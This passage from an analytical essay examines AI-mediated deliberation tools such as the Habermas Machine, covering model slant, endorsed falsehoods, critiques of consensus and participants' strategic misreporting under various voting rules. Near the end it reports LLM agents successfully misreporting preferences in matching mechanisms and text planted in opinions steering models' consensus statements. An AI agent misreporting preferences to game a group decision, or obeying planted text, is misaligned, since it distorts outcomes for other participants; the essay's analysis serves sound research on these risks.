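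A Habermas Machine session has only two rounds, so there is much less opportunity for amplification. Participants also vote on and criticize the statements, which can remove a slant they notice. The risk would be greater in the design that Tessler and colleagues (2026) suggest for a thousand people. Each table of ten would produce a statement, and the machine would combine these ten at a time, then combine the ten resulting statements into one. If each of the three levels moved the text a tenth of the remaining way towards the model's preferred position, the final statement would be about 27 percent of the way there. Combining statements would tend to cancel random errors from different tables, but not a slant they all shared.

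Selection can correct a slant only if the drafts differ in how they lean. If all 16 lean the same way, the reward model can at best choose the least slanted. Chooi and colleagues found in simulation that generated statements on abortion fit an all-conservative electorate poorly, which may be an example of this.

Developers' instructions can also slant a model's output. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's "Explain this post" feature, in which the Grok model adds context to a post, and tested it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. They estimated that Grok's claims supported a pro-life post's stance 24 percentage points more often than a pro-choice post's. Most of the gap came from a guideline that asked for "challenging mainstream narratives", and without it the gap was not significant. One line of a prompt can therefore determine which side a model helps, and participants who see only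 the finished statements cannot know about it.

### False claims that everyone likes

Endorsement doesn't measure whether a statement is accurate. Suppose a candidate statement falsely claims that new road markings would prevent as many injuries as lower speed limits. It appeals both to people who want safer roads and to people who want to keep the present limits. If all five members of a group prefer it to every accurate alternative, then the mean, the minimum, Nash welfare, the Schulze method and the veto core all select it. Better predictions of endorsement would only make the false statement more certain to be selected.

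Criticism helps if someone in the group knows the claim is wrong. That person can object and the generator can respond, but the other four may still rank a version with the false claim first. Generators can also add errors. Tessler and colleagues (2026) point out that checking whether a statement combining 1,000 opinions includes some that nobody expressed is already hard.

The designers left accuracy out on purpose. In the *Science* paper, they argue that other democratic processes share this weakness, and that the machine should be part of a larger process that can include expert testimony. In their 2026 paper, they suggest that an AI assistant could answer participants' questions from vetted material. Participants could also attach notes to doubtful claims, and a system like the Habermas Machine could choose which notes the group sees.

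Choosing notes this way would again rely on endorsement to find the truth. Community Notes gives some reason to think this can work, because notes approved by people with different viewpoints reduced belief in misleading claims. However, most posts with a proposed note never display one. Community Notes raters judge whether a note is helpful, often with a source in front of them, while people rating a group statement are asked whether they agree with it and how good its argument is, not whether its claims are true.

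Removing false statements before the vote would be more reliable when the facts are clear, but it would give power to whoever decides what is false. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that efforts to improve a deliberation could turn into "cooking the books" by unfairly silencing a minority.

### Whether agreement should be the goal

Some political theorists object to the aim of using a machine to generate consensus. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement such a machine produces, how morally inclusive it is, and what idea of rationality it assumes.

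Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine's designers misread Habermas. They named it after him because he proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. On Palomo Hernández's reading, Habermas asks only that people argue with an openness to reaching agreement, and in a 2022 article he calls consensus "unattainable". A deliberation that ends with a clear view of an irreconcilable conflict can therefore be a success, but it would count as a failure for a machine built to produce agreements.

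Palomo Hernández also objects that participants never answer one another's arguments. In his view, deliberation should help people work out what they want, whereas the machine takes their preferences as given and tries to satisfy them. Some people did change their positions in the experiments, which counts somewhat against this. He replies that such changes come from an algorithm's calculation of what people will accept, not from an exchange of reasons. That seems too strong, since the statements contained reasons that other members had given. However, nobody could question the person who gave them.

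His claim that the process can't end without agreement is only partly right. The procedure always produces a statement, because the Schulze method picks a winner even if everyone dislikes it. But participants also rate their agreement, and low ratings would show that the group remains divided. In the 2022 experiments, more than half of the rounds on divisive questions ended without a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. The public will learn about such divisions only if the organizers publish the ratings along with the statement.

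The designers reply that people can endorse a statement as the fair outcome of a process without fully sharing its view, which the *Science* paper calls a form of "settled disagreement". In 2026 they added that a statement could list what the group agrees on and what it still disputes, as an agenda for further discussion or a vote. They also say the system isn't meant to produce binding policies on its own.

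A statement like that is possible, but the selection rule may not choose it. Suppose the running example also includes a statement D, which sets out where the group agrees and where it doesn't, and all five people rate it 5. D wins under Nash welfare and the minimum, and ties with A under the mean. But the three majority members each rate A, their own position, at 7, so A beats D by 3 to 2 and the Schulze method, which the designers used, selects A. D also falls outside the veto core, because the majority prefers both A and B to it.

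Henrik Skaug Sætra, in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, argues that the experiments measured too little to show that deliberation had succeeded. They did not track whether people came to trust or respect those they disagreed with, so a compromise in wording might create an "illusion of consensus". He adds that people who see the AI as neutral may examine its statements less critically. Tessler and colleagues (2026) report some contrary evidence from surveys after the sessions, in which participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. These answers suggest that taking part was a good experience, but they don't measure what participants thought of one another.

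One way to keep disagreement visible is to require it in every draft, so that the vote can't remove it. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes that each candidate include a line naming the conflicts that remain unresolved. The system would then choose the statement $s$ that maximizes

$$\alpha\,\text{Endorse}(s)+\beta\,\text{Coverage}(s)+\gamma\,\text{Diversity}(s)-\delta\,\text{Erasure}(s)$$

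Coverage is higher when the statement contains something similar to each main cluster of opinion, and diversity is the same measure for minority clusters only. Erasure is a penalty for leaving out important criticisms. Facilitators and participants' representatives would agree on limits for the four weights before deliberation begins.

Zaghouani has not tested the proposal. Similarity is a weak measure of representation because a clause that dismisses an objection can still closely resemble it, and so reduce the erasure penalty. Zaghouani would also let participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them, normally up to three times a round, with a higher limit for people from underrepresented groups. These challenges could catch some of the dismissals if the people affected read the statement closely enough to notice them.

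## Misreporting opinions to sway the result

Participants can be dishonest when they write opinions or object to clauses. Someone who mildly dislikes a statement might claim to hate it so that the system works harder to please them. The Habermas Machine relies on people reporting their opinions sincerely. Tessler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that if people don't, its statements may miss the true common ground.

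A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a rule that picks one statement from people's rankings without using chance cannot be strategyproof if at least three different statements can win and no single person always gets their favorite.

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem therefore applies to the Schulze method, the Borda count and any rule that picks from the veto core. It guarantees that in some situation a voter can gain by misreporting, but not that such situations are common or easy to spot. The theorem doesn't cover votes between two options, where majority vote is strategyproof because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments therefore had nothing to gain by lying in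 the final choice between the first winner and the revised statement.

### False scores and false rankings

In the running example, the three majority members each honestly rate A, B and C at 7, 6 and 4, and the two minority members each rate them at 2, 3 and 4. How easily a member can gain by lying depends on the rule.

| Rule | Honest winner | Misreport | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | A | Both minority members score A at 1 instead of 2 | B, with 4.8 to A's 4.6 |
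| Minimum | C | One majority member scores C at 1 instead of 4 | B, with a minimum of 3 |
| Product | B | One majority member scores B at 4 instead of 6 | A, with 1,372 to B's 1,296 |
| Schulze | A | None helps | – |
| Veto core | B | None helps | – |

Bigger lies can achieve more. Under the mean, the minority could get C, its favorite, by scoring C at 7 and the other two statements at 1. The majority could respond by scoring A at 7 and the others at 1, and A would win again. Once everybody reports extremes, the mean depends only on how many people are on each side. It no longer reflects how strongly they feel, which was the reason for using scores.

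Under the minimum, a very low score works as a veto. A single majority member who scores both B and C at 1 makes A the winner, although both minority members disagree with A. If a minority member then scores A at 1, all three statements tie. Both sides can also sway the result under the product. For example, one minority member can make C win by scoring B at 2 and C at 7.

Exaggerating an opinion doesn't affect the result under Schulze unless it changes someone's ranking. Reordering doesn't help the minority here either, because all three majority members rank A first. The majority has no reason to reorder, since its favorite already wins.

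Nobody can gain by misreporting under the veto core in this example, for a different reason. The minority can block A and the majority can block C, whatever the other group reports. Ranking B last to get rid of it backfires, because C wins if the whole majority does so and A wins if the minority does.

In other groups, people can change the result by misreporting their rankings. In the earlier four-statement cycle, which W won, one person ranked the statements Y, Z, W, X. If that person puts Z first instead, the majority for Y over Z falls from four people to three, and so does the strength of W's path to Z. W then only ties with Z, which this person prefers to W. If the person who ranked W last also puts Z first, Z wins outright.

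### Reporting a text instead of a ranking

Voters in an ordinary election rank a fixed list of candidates. In the Habermas Machine, a misleading opinion can change the options as well as the votes, because the generator and the reward model both take it as input.

Exaggerating its opinions might help the minority in the running example get around the majority's 3 to 2 advantage. As a rough model, suppose the generator writes drafts around the average opinion, with the majority at 1 and the minority at −1. The drafts then center on 0.2. If both minority members write as if they were at −2, the center moves to −0.2. The vote would still favor the drafts closest to the majority's view, but fewer drafts would state that view in full. How real generators respond to exaggeration is an open question, and they might give an extreme opinion less weight instead of moving towards it.

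Replacing rankings with text does not avoid the theorem. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) derives it from a more general result about *game forms*, in which people take any kind of action, such as writing a paragraph, and their actions together determine an outcome. Unless one person controls the outcome or only two outcomes are possible, a game form can't guarantee that everyone has one best action regardless of what the others do. So the text that serves a participant best will sometimes depend on what the others write.

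Gibbard's 1973 theorem assumes that chance plays no role, whereas a generator picks its words partly at random. Allowing chance helps little, at least for rankings, because a strategyproof lottery must be a mixture of rules, each of which either depends on only one person's ranking or allows only two statements to win. One such lottery draws a member at random and adopts that person's favorite. In the running example, it would choose A 60 percent of the time, C 40 percent, and never the compromise B.

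Misreporting is also harder to define when people give their opinions as text. Vlek explains in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of slides on the theorem, that manipulation has a definite meaning only once someone has specified which action honestly represents each set of preferences. A person with strict preferences has one honest ranking but could write many honest paragraphs. The participant who opposed a smoking ban in the home but wanted one around children could have left out the part about children without writing anything false, and the reward model would probably have predicted a different reaction to the compromise.

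Prediction errors give people a more sympathetic motive for misreporting. If the reward model makes wrong predictions from someone's honest opinion, that person may get a fairer result by submitting a less accurate one. The horse rider who wants lower limits on country lanes might claim to oppose any statement that leaves out the lanes, to avoid being treated as a typical supporter of lower limits.

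Participants can also try to influence the language model directly. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) found that text planted in opinions can steer the consensus statements that off-the-shelf language models write, and that defenses reduce this effect.

### Pretending to disagree

The criticism round may reward people for objecting to a statement they like. Criticism raised the minority's average weight in the group statement, which Tessler and colleagues (2026) describe as a tendency to "over-weight minority viewpoints". If objecting itself raises a person's weight, a participant who likes the first statement could criticize it anyway to move the revision closer to their own view.

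This is an untested inference. The experiments didn't ask anyone to feign criticism, and the increase is an average over criticisms that were presumably mostly sincere. The revision may have shifted because the minority's objections were specific and reasonable, in which case empty complaints would have less effect.

Pretending to disagree could also backfire, because the reward model takes the criticisms as input before the next simulated election. Suppose a majority member who prefers A criticizes it, hoping for an even stronger version. If the reward model then predicts that this person prefers B, B wins. If a revision goes too far, the others can also resist it by favoring the first winner in the final choice.

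Researchers could run a first test without new participants by taking past sessions from the public data, rewriting one member's criticism to be harsher while making the same points, and generating the revised statements again. If the new revisions are closer to that member's opinion than the original ones were, harsher wording alone can sway the result.

### A model in which everyone exaggerates

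Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* (2026) analyzes what happens when everyone misreports at once. In their model, a platform combines people's reported opinions into a weighted average. Each person wants the average to be close to their true opinion, but lying has drawbacks for them, such as damage to their reputation or the discomfort of saying something they don't believe.

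With one channel for reports, let $\theta_i$ be person $i$'s true opinion, $x_i$ their report and $\pi_i$ their share of influence, so that the result is $y=\sum_i\pi_i x_i$. Each person chooses $x_i$ to minimize

$$\tfrac12\,(y-\theta_i)^2+\tfrac{c_i}{2}\,(x_i-\theta_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ sets how costly lying is for that person. There is exactly one equilibrium, a set of reports that nobody can improve on by changing only their own:

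$$x_i=y^*+\left(1+\frac{\pi_i}{c_i}\right)(\theta_i-y^*)$$

Here $y^*$ is the equilibrium result. Everyone whose opinion differs from it reports something further away from it than they really are, and people with more influence or a lower cost of lying exaggerate more. Writing $\bar\theta$ for the result under honest reports and $K_i=\pi_i^2/c_i$ for a person's power to manipulate, the total distortion is

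$$y^*-\bar\theta=\frac{\sum_i K_i(\theta_i-\bar\theta)}{1+\sum_i K_i}$$

The lies cancel out if the power to manipulate is unrelated to people's opinions. They distort the result when the people with more of that power lean one way. To see both cases, put three people at 1 and two at −1, with equal influence:

| Cost of lying, majority / minority | Majority reports | Minority reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
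| Everyone is honest | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 / 0.2 | 1.8 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 / 0.1 | 2 | −3 | 0 |

If both sides face the same penalty for lying, the result is the same as if everyone were honest, but the two sides appear twice as far apart as they are. If the minority's penalty is half the majority's, the result moves to the midpoint between the two sides, as if they were equally large. An organizer who relies on strategic reports will therefore overestimate how divided the group is.

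Ebrahimi and Franceschetti focus mainly on platforms that combine several channels, such as a council that reads comments from an online portal, a town-hall meeting and a mailing list. People can say different things in each channel. Because influence enters $K_i$ as a square, splitting attention across channels usually weakens manipulation. In one example with six people, a single channel gave a distortion of 0.174. Giving 22 percent of the attention to a second channel reduced it to 0.143, even though the most extreme person could lie more easily there. Relying on the second channel alone raised it to 0.441. Even at a low weight, a new channel can increase distortion if it makes people with extreme views more influential.

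The model assumes that people know how the platform weighs their reports, choose them once and at the same time, and can exaggerate without limit. But on a seven-point scale, someone whose honest answer is 7 can't go higher. The model also describes averaging, so it applies best to utilitarian selection or to a generator that blends opinions, and poorly to a Schulze count. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti derive these results mathematically and don't test them on people. The costs of lying in a real deliberation are unknown.

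### Rules and payments that encourage honesty

When a group only has to choose a number, using the median can remove the incentive to misreport. Suppose five people want speed limits of 20, 20, 25, 30 and 40 miles per hour. The average is 27, and someone who wants 20 can bring it down to 24 by asking for 5, but the median stays at 25. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) shows that nobody can move the median closer to their own answer by misreporting it.

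A group statement usually covers several connected questions, and the median answers to them can be inconsistent. For example, a plan for speed cameras has a number of cameras, a cost per camera and a total budget, but the median total may not equal the median number times the median cost. Dietrich and List prove that when three or more questions constrain one another in this way, no rule can always give consistent answers, treat people and positions equally, and be impossible to manipulate.

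A similar conflict arises when a system learns people's rewards from their comparisons. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that existing methods for maximizing average or minimum welfare are not strategyproof. One of these, the cautious method of Zhong and colleagues, guards against uncertain predictions but not against lies. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can destroy nearly all achievable welfare by claiming to care strongly about a feature of the output that doesn't matter to anyone.

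Preventing misreporting completely can also greatly reduce the group's welfare. With $k$ raters, any strategyproof method can end up with no more than $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare, or a fifth for a group of five. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one rater or choose between two fixed options. Either approach can produce a terrible result for the group. Most groups will be far from this worst case.

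Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each rater values each feature of an output, takes the median across raters, and chooses cautiously given the uncertainty in the estimates. A rater's possible gain from lying shrinks as they provide more comparisons. The method assumes the system can adjust each feature independently, which is doubtful for a paragraph, where adding one proposal may contradict another. The bound on lost welfare also includes a term proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $k$ is the number of raters, so the guarantee is weak when five people discuss a complicated question.

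Payments are another way to discourage lies. In the standard scheme, named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, each person pays for the loss their report causes everyone else. Suppose a point of approval is worth one dollar to every member of the running example, and the system picks the statement with the highest mean. One minority member could get B instead of A by scoring A at 1 and B at 4. That member would gain one point, but the other four would lose two points in total, so the member would owe $2 for a benefit worth $1.

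Several researchers have adapted such payments to the training of language models, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think financial incentives are often impractical. In a public deliberation, payments would also let wealthier people afford more influence. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) adds that most payment schemes cover feedback collected once, whereas people who take part repeatedly can lie now to gain influence later.

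Other mechanisms reward truthful text about facts and forecasts. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) describes how to make honest reporting the best strategy for sources that want a language model to include them in its summaries, by comparing their reports and excluding unreliable sources. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) studies truthful reports in natural language and builds on methods for getting honest forecasts from self-interested experts. Neither approach carries over easily to opinions. Forecasts can be checked against outcomes and factual reports against reliable sources, but an honest minority opinion may match nobody else's, so penalizing mismatches would also penalize honest dissent.

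No published mechanism appears to make honest opinions the best choice in a system that both writes statements and selects them by predicted endorsement.

### Limits on gaming in practice

People often don't manipulate a vote when they could, especially when they know little about the other voters. Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, had 144 people vote in committees of three, using the Borda count to choose among four options with different cash payoffs. One member of each committee knew the others' preferences. These informed members voted sincerely 31 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the uninformed members.

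Some informed members seem to have voted insincerely to secure their second choice, which would have won anyway, rather than to change the winner. Trying for their first choice could gain them five units of the experiment's currency, but they risked losing at least six if the others voted unexpectedly. This risk disappeared when informed members could also see the others' actual votes, and about half of those who could improve the outcome did so.

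Simple rules are easier to game. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) reports an experiment on dividing a budget. When proposals were averaged and the best strategy was easy to identify, people made the extreme proposals that theory predicts. Results under a version of the median were mixed. Telling participants that a system averages their scores may therefore encourage them to exaggerate.

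Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments didn't know what the others had written, and they couldn't easily work out how a given sentence would affect the drafts or the predictions. But people can often guess what others think about familiar political questions. Tessler and colleagues (2026) also warn that some people may learn to manipulate the system through repeated use, without understanding how it works. They call for research and *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a system fail. No published experiment appears to have given participants in such a system a reason to misreport their opinions.

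AI assistants could make misreporting easier. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents with full information about everyone's preferences successfully misreported their own under the Boston mechanism, a procedure best known for assigning students to schools. Under another mechanism, their misreports rarely helped. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether language models can find a false ballot that improves their result. This matters most for sites like Habermolt, where agents already act for their users.

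Participants' real votes on the finalists limit how much a misleading opinion can sway the result. If someone's exaggeration leads to four finalists that the others dislike, the others can still rank the worst one last and criticize the winner. With four finalists, however, participants can also rank strategically.

A system could also check opinions against the vote by comparing each person's actual ranking with the one the reward model predicted from their text. A large difference might mean that the text was insincere, but it might equally mean that the model misread an honest person, so organizers should respond by asking questions rather than excluding anyone.

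Identity checks guard against a cruder form of gaming, the use of fake accounts. If the two minority members in the running example each created one, they would have four of the seven votes, and C would win under Schulze. Members recruited and verified for a citizens' assembly can't easily do this, but users of an open website might.

A stronger measure is to link what each person says in different places to one identity. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that this never increases anyone's power to manipulate and usually reduces it, although total distortion can still rise if people's lies no longer cancel each other out. Linking may also discourage honesty, since part of the Habermas Machine's appeal is that people can express unpopular views without the others knowing whose they are. Organizers should therefore verify that each participant is one real person without attaching names to the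 opinions.
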